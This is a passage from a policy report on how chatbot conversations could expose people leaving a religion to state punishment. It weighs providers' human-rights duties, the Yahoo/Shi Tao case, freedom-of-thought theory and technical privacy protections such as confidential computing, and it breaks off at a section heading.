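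A state looking for unknown apostates needs to search many people's conversations with little effort, while a state investigating a known suspect needs access to that person's records. The ranking below is a judgement based on the incidents and studies above, with 1 as the most useful. It leaves out domestic chatbots, whose records a government can demand directly.

| Route | Finding unknown apostates | Investigating a known suspect |
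|---|---|---|
| Exposed database | 1: readable text from many people, but only when a leak occurs | 3: a full history, if the suspect used that app |
| Accidental publication | 2: free and readable, but few conversations and often no name | 4: useful only if the suspect shared a chat |
| Network observation | 3: covers a whole country, but with many false alarms | 2: works on one connection for months, but gives no text |
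| Bribed employee | 4: needs a name or an account to look up | 1: can find the account and perhaps the conversations |

Network observation rises in the second column because the base rate is higher. Suppose police already suspect a man of leaving Islam, and 1 in 20 of his conversations concerns it. If software catches half of those conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about 96 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 5 percent for the general population. A flag would still be poor evidence in court because it contains none of his words, but it could give police a reason to take his phone.

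## What does Article 18 ask of a company rather than a state?

Article 18 does not legally bind companies. A provider's duties to people leaving a religion come from a non-binding United Nations standard for all businesses and from the company's own promises. These sources strongly support a duty not to help enforce apostasy laws, but give weaker support to a duty to redesign the chatbot.

### From "every organ of society" to a chatbot company

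The Declaration mainly concerns what governments owe people, but its preamble calls on "every individual and every organ of society" to promote human rights and help secure them. The legal scholar Louis Henkin argued in 1999 that this phrase covers everyone, including companies. Even if he was right, the preamble is too general to determine how long a company may keep a chat log.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are more specific. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed them over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They call businesses "specialized organs of society", which echoes the preamble. A United Nations guide describes them as the standard of practice expected of every business, but says they are not legally binding in themselves. The Principles state, in a passage quoted by Backer (2024), that they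 create no new obligations under international law. A convert therefore could not sue OpenAI simply for ignoring them. They still apply to companies that have never endorsed them.

Under the Principles, companies must respect at least the rights in the Declaration and the Covenant. They should publish a commitment to do so, investigate how their products could harm people, and help repair any harm they cause or contribute to. Before adding a memory feature, for example, a provider should consider what might happen to a user in Riyadh whose saved notes mention leaving Islam. It should also consult the people at risk, but contacting Saudi users directly could expose them, so it would do better to ask refugees and ex-Muslim groups abroad.

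A company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. If a provider gives Saudi police a user's chats and a court sentences the user to death, the state causes the harm and the provider contributes to it, so the provider should help remedy it. If a user's brother reads the chats on an unlocked phone, the provider's product is linked to the harm. The provider may not have contributed to it, but should still try to make such harm less likely. A provider that kept old chats without a good reason and then lost them in a breach would be closer to the first case.

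Under the Principles, a company that can't deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe, especially irreversible harm such as an execution. People leaving a religion in secret therefore deserve attention even if they make up a tiny share of a chatbot's users.

The Principles call for both non-discrimination and "particular attention" to people at heightened risk. A company can pay special attention to one group's privacy without discriminating, because the risk here depends on the danger a person faces, whatever they believe. Ahmed Shaheed's *Freedom of thought* (2021), his report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, lists Bhutan, India, Nepal and Sri Lanka among the states with anti-conversion laws. A Hindu in India who is thinking of becoming a Christian or a Muslim has the same claim to that attention from a provider as a Saudi who is thinking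 of leaving Islam.

A provider also shouldn't try to work out which of its users are leaving a religion, because a list of suspected apostates would be more dangerous than any single conversation. Giving every user the same protection avoids creating that list and largely answers the complaint about favouritism.

### What AI companies have promised

Google, Microsoft and Meta have published human rights policies that refer to the Guiding Principles. Google's policy also commits the company to respecting the rights in the Declaration. These policies cover each company as a whole, so they should apply to Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI.

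OpenAI requires government requests for user data to be consistent with human rights norms. This condition is narrower but more practical. It does not limit how long OpenAI keeps conversations or what it reports to police on its own initiative.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) listed principles that Claude used during training to judge its own answers, and some of them came from the Declaration. One was to prefer answers that respected freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and another concerned privacy. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why.

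Both constitutions guide the model's behaviour but make no promise about how Anthropic's staff handle data, so a user can't treat either as a privacy guarantee. Claude could discuss a user's doubts respectfully while the company kept the conversation for two years because an automated system had flagged it. Anthropic's policy on government requests doesn't state a human rights test, though it would be odd for the company to hold its model to the Declaration and its legal department to a lower standard.

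A specific promise can have legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, so OpenAI would take a risk by ignoring its own published condition. A general statement of respect for human rights would be much harder to enforce.

Some governments reject the right to change religion, so an American company that applies Article 18 to their citizens might appear to be overruling them. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told VentureBeat that the company chose principles such as the Declaration's because they "enjoy broad agreement" and came from a participatory process. Broad agreement is a weaker defence of this clause than of most others, because Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration and the Covenant's wording was a compromise. Muslim countries were themselves divided. In 1948 Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah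 Khan, defended the freedom to change religion by citing the Qur'an.

A company that refuses to hand over a doubter's chats does not change the country's law. The state still has its own police and courts, and the company has only declined to help them. Using the chatbot to urge Saudis to leave Islam would overrule the state in a stronger sense, but Article 18 does not require companies to do that.

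### How Yahoo helped identify Shi Tao

In 2004, shortly before the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Chinese government forbade journalists to cover it. Shi Tao, who worked for a business newspaper, sent the instruction from his Yahoo email account to a pro-democracy group abroad.

On 22 April 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for information about the account. In its request, the bureau mentioned suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities", according to Lantos (2007), who chaired the US House Foreign Affairs Committee. Yahoo China supplied details that helped the authorities identify Shi. Police arrested him that November, and in April 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo's role became public when the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders published the verdict.

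Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress in February 2006 that the company had not known what the investigation was about when it disclosed the data. In its *Testimony Before the Subcommittees on Africa, Global Human Rights and International Operations*, Yahoo condemned punishing people for free expression but said the law had required its Chinese operation to provide the information.

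Congressional investigators found that Callahan's account was wrong. Yahoo's lawyers in China had seen the reference to state secrets, and a member of the team that prepared Callahan to testify had a copy of the request. Yahoo had not hired a translator to check it. Callahan learned about the problem six months after testifying but did not correct the record.

The committee held another hearing on 6 November 2007. Callahan maintained that Yahoo had not known the case was political or involved a journalist. Representative Chris Smith replied that not knowing something was one thing, but "it's another thing altogether to choose not to know", according to eWeek's *Yahoo Takes a Congressional Mugging*. *Yahoo's Lashing Highlights Risks Of China Market* (Boles, Clark and Tam, 2007) reported that Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother.

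A week later Yahoo settled a lawsuit over the case on undisclosed terms, according to Mark (2007), in *Yahoo Settles Jailed Chinese Journalist Lawsuit*. The suit also concerned Wang Xiaoning, a pro-democracy writer whose details Yahoo had given to the authorities, according to World Organization for Human Rights USA's *Yahoo Settles Case Amid Pressure from Congress and Mounting Legal Challenges* (2007). Under the settlement, Yahoo was to set up a human rights fund. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit alleged that the man Yahoo chose to run the fund had spent some of its money on himself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Yahoo! lawsuit (re China)*. Shi left prison in August 2013, after almost nine years.

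In October 2008 Yahoo, Google and Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative. Shi's imprisonment was one of the main reasons for the talks that led to it, which began before the 2007 hearing. Members agree to interpret government demands narrowly, to consider the risks before storing data in a country, and to let independent assessors review their practices. Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2013.

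Membership doesn't enable an outside assessor to evaluate a disclosure that the company is forbidden to mention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, resigned in 2013 because American secrecy rules prevented companies from telling other members about surveillance by the National Security Agency.

### What the case settled about local law

No court decided whether Yahoo should have obeyed the Chinese order. *Shi Tao, Yahoo!*, a 2007 paper on the case, says Yahoo may have been legally "off the hook" but no legal argument could save it from public condemnation. The paper also examines the different choices Google and Microsoft made in China. Google launched a Chinese search engine in 2006 but kept its email and blogging services out of the country, so Chinese police couldn't simply order local staff to hand over a user's messages.

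Yahoo's main mistake therefore came before the police request. It had put user data within reach of the Chinese police, and Lantos found that it had no procedure for its headquarters to review police requests. By the time an employee in Beijing received the order, he or she might have been arrested for refusing. A chatbot provider considering a data centre in Saudi Arabia must also decide whether to put user data within reach of the police, and it can learn from what happened to Shi.

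A government's request for user data may describe an apostasy case as something else. Lantos argued that anyone familiar with China would have recognised "state secrets" as a label for cases against political or religious dissidents. A reviewer who sees "terrorism" in a Saudi request needs similar knowledge, since Saudi Arabia has classified calls for atheism as terrorism. A company can't defend itself by saying the request didn't mention religion if its reviewer never asked what the user had done.

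Under the Guiding Principles, companies should obey applicable laws but "seek ways to honour" human rights when the two conflict (Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 23*). This doesn't give them general permission to break laws they dislike. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate. *When national laws conflict with international human rights*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's (BIICL) recommendations for business, also starts from the principle that companies should follow national law.

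A provider with no staff or assets in Pakistan can comply with both parts of the rule fairly easily. It can refuse an order from a Pakistani court and follow US law, which generally forbids it to hand over the text. A provider with an office in Karachi should demand a written order, ask what the user is accused of, challenge the order in court if it can and disclose as little as possible. If none of this works, it may have to choose between its employees' safety and the user's. No published principle resolves that dilemma well, so providers have a strong reason to keep the logs, and the people who can open them, outside the country.

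Strict duties could drive providers out of a country and leave people there with worse tools. A Saudi doubter who lost access to ChatGPT might turn to HUMAIN Chat, which the state can control directly, or to an obscure app with an unprotected database. This is a good reason not to demand that providers withdraw from every country that punishes apostasy, but it doesn't justify handing over users' data. A company that gives police one doubter's chats to avoid being blocked makes its service unsafe for all the others. A provider can often serve a country from abroad without opening an office there. If the government blocks the service because the provider won't disclose user data, the provider should accept the block.

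### Whether a log of someone's doubts is thought or data

Inner freedom of belief is absolute, while privacy can be lawfully limited. If a chat log counted as part of a person's thinking, rather than only as private information, no government could lawfully demand it, even with a warrant.

Shaheed described four possible parts of freedom of thought. Under these, nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or alter their thoughts by improper means, and governments may also have to create conditions in which people can think freely. Jubilee Campaign and others argued that a diary, a search history or the contents of a phone can be part of a person's thinking as well as a record of it, an idea philosophers call extended cognition. Shaheed reported this argument but did not adopt it. He warned that absolute protection for such records would create problems,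 including in criminal justice, and noted that the right to privacy already gives them some protection.

*The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) found his report too "Cartesian" because it mostly treats thought as something that happens inside the head. The paper said he could have gone further, and cited philosophers who argue that a forced search of someone's phone could violate freedom of thought.

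On one version of this theory, an object is part of a person's mind only if its contents are readily available and the person accepts them more or less automatically. A chatbot history is readily available, but a sensible user doesn't automatically accept the chatbot's answers. It is therefore more plausible to count the user's questions as thought than the chatbot's replies.

*What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by O'Callaghan and Shiner, proposes absolute protection for two kinds of thinking outside the head: using diaries and some internet searches to govern one's own life, and thinking aloud with other people to find the truth. A woman asking a chatbot whether she still believes in God is arguably doing both, although it is debatable whether a chatbot counts as someone to think with.

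McCarthy-Jones, in *The state can read your mind, we must act now*, applies the argument to chatbots. He says the law should treat what people type as protected thought when it is genuinely exploratory and unfinished. He notes that in 2025 Britain's technology secretary had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations. That example complicates his proposal, because the public may have a legitimate interest in how a minister uses a chatbot for government work.

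Other scholars want to keep the absolute right narrow. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, point out that courts can require witnesses to say what they know about a crime, which would be impossible if every mental state were absolutely secret. They accept that some thoughts, such as political opinions, may deserve absolute secrecy, but say that anyone proposing it needs a compelling justification.

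In *What is thought, or what should it be?* (2025), Ligthart argues that the right to freedom of thought mainly covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives. He relies partly on the European Court of Human Rights, which protects only views with a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Loss of faith is clearly serious and important, but someone who wavers between belief and doubt may not have a cogent or cohesive view. The test could therefore protect a settled atheist better than someone still deciding. In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), Ligthart also disputes that the right is completely absolute.

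Christoph Bublitz, to whom Ligthart is responding, would define thought broadly and judge how serious an interference was by the importance of the thought and the intrusiveness of the method. This approach works better for chatbots because it distinguishes a company's routine storage of a message from an interrogator's demand to read months of religious doubts.

On balance, ordinary logging affects the user's privacy rather than her inner freedom of belief. She chose to type the words, and the provider neither made her reveal her religion nor punished her for it. Her inner freedom is at stake once a state uses the log to punish her for not believing. That punishment would be a violation even if the log is only data, because the ban on punishing thoughts applies however the state discovered them. According to Shaheed, it also applies when the state is wrong about what someone thinks. A student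 punished for apostasy over homework on Islamic law would therefore have the same complaint as a real convert.

Logging may also affect thought indirectly. Shaheed cites research suggesting that people censor themselves when they know they are being watched, and an argument that thorough surveillance changes what they read and eventually what they think. EFF (2025) warns of a similar effect on chatbot users who lack privacy protections. If a woman in Lahore stops asking about her doubts because she fears the log, she has lost some of her freedom to think, even if nobody ever reads the log.

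A provider therefore doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute before acting. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* observes that the law treats a chatbot conversation as an ordinary record, protected only by the provider's retention choices and the user's habits. A provider that keeps the record and hands it over contributes to a punishment that Article 18 never permits.

### Duties, from the easiest to the most demanding

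The grades below are judgements. A duty is "strong" if the Guiding Principles or a company's own promise supports it fairly directly and it rarely conflicts with anyone else's safety. A duty is "weak" if it relies mostly on analogy or places a heavy burden on other people.

| Duty | Main support | Main difficulty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not volunteer information about a user's religion to the authorities | The duty not to contribute to abuses | A report about a threat to life may reveal religion too | Strong |
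| Refuse requests that aim to punish apostasy or blasphemy, and ask for the facts behind vague charges | Guiding Principle 23; OpenAI's and Google's policies; the Yahoo case | Police can lie | Strong |
| Investigate the risks to people leaving a religion before launching a feature or opening an office | The Guiding Principles; Shaheed | Consulting these users can expose them | Strong |
| Publish government requests by country and alleged offence | EFF and Shaheed on transparency | Secrecy orders; false labels | Fairly strong |
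| Keep logs, and staff who can open them, out of states that punish apostasy | The Yahoo case; the Global Network Initiative | The state may block the service | Fairly strong |
| Help users whom the company's disclosure has harmed | The Guiding Principles on remedy | The user may be in prison or dead | Strong in principle, hard to carry out |
| Tell users plainly who could read their conversations | Respect for privacy and informed choice | A warning may frighten or expose them | Moderate |
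| Delete all users' conversations sooner | Less data to disclose or lose | Safety checks and court orders | Moderate |
| Redesign the chatbot so that the provider cannot read conversations | Shaheed's call for alternatives that respect rights | Cost; harder to detect violence and abuse | Weak as a general duty, stronger as an option for at-risk users |

EFF would put more weight on refusing weak requests than the table shows. It says AI companies should insist on warrants, resist unlawful bulk surveillance and tell users how many government requests they receive. Its argument rests on the US Constitution, so it applies most directly to American police. However, the users in the most danger would get the least protection if a provider demanded a warrant in California but accepted a letter from a ministry in Riyadh.

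Yahoo's experience shows why a company should plan a remedy in advance. Yahoo had given Shi's family no help by the second hearing, more than three years after it disclosed his data. The lawsuit relied partly on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that statute, so a jailed chatbot user might have less chance of forcing a settlement. A provider could arrange now to pay for a user's lawyer, support their family and help with an asylum claim if its disclosure endangers them.

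Shaheed's recommendations support redesign only in general terms. He asks technology companies to consider how their products might violate freedom of thought "in the hands of third parties" and to adopt alternatives that comply better with human rights. O'Callaghan and colleagues describe his recommendations to governments and civil society as aspirational, and much the same could be said of those to companies. He recommends on-device processing of raw data only for neurotechnology, which records brain activity. A person's typed account of losing their faith may reveal more than any current brain scan, so there is a reasonable case for extending that recommendation to chatbots. But Shaheed did not make that case, and a provider that can't read conversations also can't detect a user planning to poison his father.

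## Which technical protections would help, and what would they cost?

Some technical protections can stop the provider from reading a conversation, so nobody can get the text from the provider through demands, bribes or hacking. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI systems built this way, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI began testing one with a few business customers in November 2026. But these systems don't protect a user if an officer has their unlocked phone, and some ways of keeping chats from the provider leave more of the chat text on the phone.

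### Keeping less on the server

The simplest protection is for providers to erase deleted chats sooner. If a provider keeps deleted chats for 30 days, someone who talks to a chatbot every day and promptly deletes each chat still has about a month of text on its servers. A three-day limit would reduce that to about a tenth, and if police asked the provider to preserve the user's data, it could save only the last three days of deleted chats. Shorter retention does little for a user whom police are already watching, because they can send the request on the day the user chats.

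Using a chatbot without an account makes it harder to link the stored text to a name, but doesn't reduce how much text the provider stores.

### Why a chatbot can't copy a messenger's encryption

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption. When a woman writes to her sister, her phone encrypts the message and only her sister's phone can decrypt it, so WhatsApp's servers pass on text they cannot read. With a chatbot, the message goes to a model on the provider's own computers, and the model must read it to answer. The provider is therefore one of the two ends, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* points out.

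*Encrypted ChatGPT?* (Servan-Schreiber, 2025) describes two ways to run a model without giving the provider the key to the user's encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but it is so slow that an answer could take hours or days. Confidential computing, the practical method, runs the model in sealed hardware that its operator cannot look into. Servan-Schreiber's company, Tinfoil, sells a chatbot that uses this hardware, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

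Client-side encryption of saved history is a more limited protection. The user's device encrypts conversations before storing them with the provider, which never gets the key. This protects saved chats from a court order, but by itself it doesn't stop the provider from reading new messages as they arrive. A commenter in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, a privacy forum thread, makes a similar criticism of the chatbot from Proton, an encrypted email company. Proton cannot read the saved history, but its servers handle the text before encrypting it.

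### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers a question

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to a system called Private Cloud Compute. Suppose a man asks his phone to help him write a letter telling his parents that he no longer believes. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what would happen if the request needed the larger model:

1. The phone prepares a request with his question and the model it needs, and leaves his identity out of the routing information. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it.
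2. Apple's data centre offers the phone a small group of servers. The computer that picks them doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person to a server that someone has tampered with.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and its attestation, a cryptographic statement of which software the server is running. It compares this with a public log of Apple's releases, from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. If the software isn't in the log, the phone sends that server nothing.
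4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Administrators cannot log in to the server remotely, and it has no general-purpose logging that might keep a copy.

If a court ordered Apple to hand over the question the next day, Apple should have nothing to give, but the letter would still be on the man's phone.

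He must still trust Apple, which designs the chips, signs the server software and writes the phone software that does the checking. Apple accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might extract data, but tries to ensure that the attacker could get only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. Apple may also wait up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a new version could run for weeks before outsiders can examine it. A government could order Apple to write a version that secretly copied requests, but phones would reject it unless Apple listed it in the log, where researchers might notice it.

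In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone there, partly because of side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires proof based on hardware from at least two independent makers.

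Other companies can use the same method without Apple's chips. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a version for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The user's device and the sealed hardware agree on a temporary key, and the hardware proves that it is genuine.

### Chatbots that use sealed hardware

In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode of its Meta AI chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody else, including Meta, can read these conversations and that Meta does not save them. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). This would help someone who hears a parent coming, although any screenshots would remain.

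It is less clear whether outsiders can verify Meta's promise. TechRepublic reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public logs meant for this purpose and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and the other ten had not started at all. In May, users may therefore have had to take Meta's word, though these findings do not show that Meta can read the chats.

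Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal, also protects saved conversations. The user creates a passkey, a sign-in credential stored on the device, and the app uses it to derive encryption keys that never leave the device, according to heise's *Confer*. The chatbot's model runs in sealed hardware. Users can sync their history between devices, but Confer's makers cannot unlock it, according to TechRadar's *Signal’s founder is taking on ChatGPT*. Confer publishes its software so that users can check what its servers run.

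### What OpenAI has released

Sam Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline. That November, OpenAI put client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages on its long-term roadmap. It said this would help keep private conversations inaccessible even to the company, and promised more details in the "very near future".

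By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently still not released this encryption to ordinary users. The table shows the related features it had introduced.

| Date in 2026 | Feature | Who can use it | Does it stop OpenAI from reading chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Advanced Account Security | ChatGPT users who opt in | No |
| 19 August (preview) | Private Safety Processing | Eligible business and developer customers | Designed to keep stored content from staff |
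| 20 October | Locked chats | Free and paying ChatGPT users | No |
| 25 November (test) | Private Inference | A small group of business customers | Designed to |

OpenAI is testing Private Inference, its version of confidential computing. It processes prompts and answers in isolated hardware that even OpenAI cannot see into, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that the project's leader called the test a first step towards private intelligence for everyone and said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity. OpenAI still seems to plan a consumer version, since a job advertisement reposted in Teal's *Software Engineer, Private Computing* is for someone to build private inference and storage "across ChatGPT".

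Anthropic's closest equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is also for businesses. It stores the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys, and sends misuse alerts to the customer without Anthropic staff reviewing the chats, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). If a charity advising people who leave Islam qualified for it, it could keep the records away from Anthropic, but would then have to protect them from police and hackers itself.

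### What helps when someone has the phone

Encryption protects a message on its way to a device, but the device must decrypt the message to show it. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout made this point to Sataua about text messages, and it also applies to chatbots. An officer holding an unlocked phone can read an encrypted Confer history as easily as the owner can. Protecting the user from that officer requires a feature that hides or removes what is on the phone.

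ChatGPT's locked chats hide selected conversations, including their titles, behind a four-digit PIN. Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* says OpenAI intends them mainly for situations like handing someone your phone. They work well for that, since a cousin who borrows the phone will not see a title like "Doubts about the Quran" in the chat list.

Locked chats offer less protection against someone who is deliberately searching. ChatGPT groups them in a project named "Locked chats", so the user may have to explain what is in it. On some phones, the device's unlock method also opens these chats, according to The News' *ChatGPT Locked Chats add pin protection for private conversations*. A husband who knows his wife's passcode may therefore not need the PIN. Locking a chat also does not remove ChatGPT's earlier memories of it, so he could ask the chatbot about them.

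Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes the locked chats, so a relative who reset it could not read them. Police could still force the user to reveal the PIN.

OpenAI's Advanced Account Security protects users from someone who gets into their email or takes over their phone number. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) says the feature is meant for people at increased risk, including political dissidents. It replaces the password with a passkey or a physical security key, turns off account recovery by email and text message, shortens sign-in sessions, and alerts the user when someone logs in. But OpenAI cannot restore access for someone who loses all their keys, and a relative who knows the phone's passcode may be able to use a passkey saved on it.

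New features can also expose conversations. Since August 2026, words from a spoken ChatGPT conversation can appear on an iPhone's lock screen, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

### When storage on the device makes seizure worse

A model that runs entirely on the user's own phone or laptop gives the strongest protection against the provider, which never receives the conversation, so no employee or foreign court can obtain it from a server. Someone monitoring the network sees at most that the user downloaded a large file. But models small enough to run on these devices give weaker answers, and many people can't afford a device that runs a good one. A bad answer, like a leak, could hurt someone who asks how to leave a marriage safely after losing their faith.

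Keeping the only copy of a chat history on a laptop also means that nobody can delete it remotely if the laptop is seized. If the history is stored in an account, a user who has escaped abroad can delete it from another device, or a friend with the sign-in details can do so after an arrest. Police may already have copied or photographed it, but a phone that they have only switched off might show nothing when it reconnects.

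Storing chats only on the device is best for someone who fears a foreign government's request for data more than a raid. In Iran, where a raid is the greater danger, a local model that saves nothing after the session would be safer, although the model itself would still be on the laptop and traces of the text might remain.

The table compares these protections. The comparison is a judgement based on how they work, and it assumes that police or the relative can unlock the phone.

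| Protection | Police holding the phone | A relative | A court order to the provider | An insider at the provider | A network observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Only if it also clears the visible history | Same as for police | Leaves less to hand over | Leaves less to steal | No help |
| No account | No account history, but browser traces | Same as for police | Harder to link to a name; text remains | Same as for a court order | No help |
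| Storage on the device only | Can make things worse | Keeps chats off a shared tablet, but not off this phone | Protects saved chats; the provider still reads new messages | Same as for a court order | No help |
| Client-side encryption of saved history | No help | No help | Protects saved chats, but not new messages | Same as for a court order | No help |
| Confidential computing | No help | No help | Strong, if it works as designed | Strong, if it works as designed | Hides the words, but perhaps not message sizes |
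| Model on the user's own device | No help if it saves a history | Same as for police | Strong: no provider has the text | Strong | Shows at most the download |
| App lock or locked chats | Weak if police can force the PIN | Good against a glance | No help | No help | No help |
| Disappearing chats | Strong after the session ends, except for screenshots | Same as for police | Depends on what the server keeps | Depends on what the server keeps | No help |

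No single row covers all five threats. Confidential computing and disappearing chats complement each other best, and Meta's Incognito Chat combines them.

### What the protections cost

The most serious drawback is that the provider may miss someone in danger. If nobody at Anthropic had been able to read the Bahawalpur teenager's messages, the company might never have reported the alleged poisoning. Automated checks could still run inside sealed hardware and, for example, show a crisis line when they found signs of suicidal thoughts, without telling anyone else. But they couldn't easily get help to a third person without revealing something about the conversation.

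OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to solve this problem for businesses. Software looks for patterns across many interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The business can then investigate the alert using its own records. This would work less well for individual users, because OpenAI would have nobody else to ask. A reviewer who saw only "violence, severe" could not tell a murder plan from a frightened convert's angry sentence about his brother, and would have to either ignore the alert or report the user without knowing what he wrote.

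Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether such checks can replace stored text. Anthropic called its 30-day retention rule for its strongest models "essential", though it expected the rule to be unpopular and put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI says it can serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data.

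Any safety exception also weakens the promise of privacy. Under OpenAI's 2025 plan, automated systems could still flag threats to someone's life for a small team of human reviewers, so a convert who wrote about violence at home might lose the protection when it mattered most. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems.

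Providers would also lose data they use to improve their models. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which could protect vulnerable people. But the excerpts come with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including location, and OpenAI admits its filter can miss identifying details. The setting that allows this is on by default for consumer plans. OpenAI could use only conversations that people agree to share, but those might not represent what most users ask.

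Encrypting chat history may not require giving up long-term memory. Axios reports that ChatGPT's long-term memory requires OpenAI to have access to user data, but Confer's encrypted history suggests that the user's device could hold the key and supply old conversations to the model as needed. This would be harder for features that work while the device is off, and someone who lost the key could also lose the history.

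Private chatbots can also cost users money. Confer's free plan allows 20 messages a day and five active chats, and unlimited use costs $35 a month, according to Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*. Many of the people most at risk could not afford the paid plan, or could not pay without leaving a record that a relative might see.

Encryption could also conflict with a court's order to preserve evidence. A provider that stores only encrypted chats can preserve them, but the court may be unable to read them. With such encryption, The New York Times might have been unable to examine how ChatGPT used its articles, and a family suing over a chatbot's role in a death could lose its best evidence. A court might order the provider to start recording readable text. Servan-Schreiber warns that, unless outsiders can verify the software, a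 provider could turn off the protection without users noticing.

### Protection for everyone or a special mode

A private mode that people have to turn on can itself single out those who use it. WhatsApp can see that someone has opened Incognito Chat, though not what they typed, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). If Meta keeps a record that someone opened it, US law protects that record much less than the text of the chat.

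Using the private mode reveals less about a person when more people who aren't leaving a religion also use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 user in 10,000 is leaving a religion, and that half of those people use the mode but only 1 percent of everyone else does. About 0.5 percent of the mode's users would then be leaving a religion, 50 times the average of 0.01 percent. If 40 percent of everyone else used it, the share would be about 0.0125 percent, only slightly above the average.

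One reason to protect everyone by default, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute, is that nobody has to select the protection, so using it reveals nothing about a person's beliefs. But a default would also protect every user who is planning violence, and the provider would have to supply hardware for all users and lose access to their data. An optional mode would be cheaper and could arrive sooner, though people planning violence could choose it too.

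Some protections have few enough drawbacks to give everyone now. A provider could keep chat titles out of notifications, delete unflagged chats sooner and offer a disappearing mode in the same menu as ordinary chats. Confidential computing is harder to justify turning on for everyone immediately. A provider could first turn it on for everyone in countries that punish apostasy or blasphemy, which would avoid singling out individuals but miss people whose VPNs hide their country. Confidential computing would also prevent the provider from reading threats made in chats in places such as Pakistan.

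## Should the chatbot warn the user, and how?

The chatbot should warn the user, but the warning should be short and neutral, and the app should show it outside the saved conversation. Most providers can still read what their users type, so people leaving a religion protect themselves mainly by choosing what to write, and they can't choose well without knowing who might read it. But a clumsy warning can frighten someone out of asking, or put the word "apostasy" into a log that did not contain it.

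### Why the provider should speak first

The user bears nearly all the risk. If a conversation reaches police in Riyadh, the provider may get bad publicity, while the user may go to prison. The provider also knows things the user can't easily find out, such as how long it keeps deleted chats and whether reviewers read some of them. A woman who accepted the terms to get help with homework has not meaningfully agreed to let the company store her account of losing her faith.

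Chatbots also encourage people to disclose personal information. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some felt that the chatbot's follow-up questions led them to disclose more, and one said ChatGPT was the only place that asked her for information unprompted. A chatbot that asks a doubter how old she is and what her father does collects details that could identify her. Because the chatbot asked for those details, its provider has more reason than a search engine's provider to tell her where they go.

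A warning would add little if users already understood all this. The evidence suggests that many of them are suspicious but badly informed.

### What users believe about chatbot privacy

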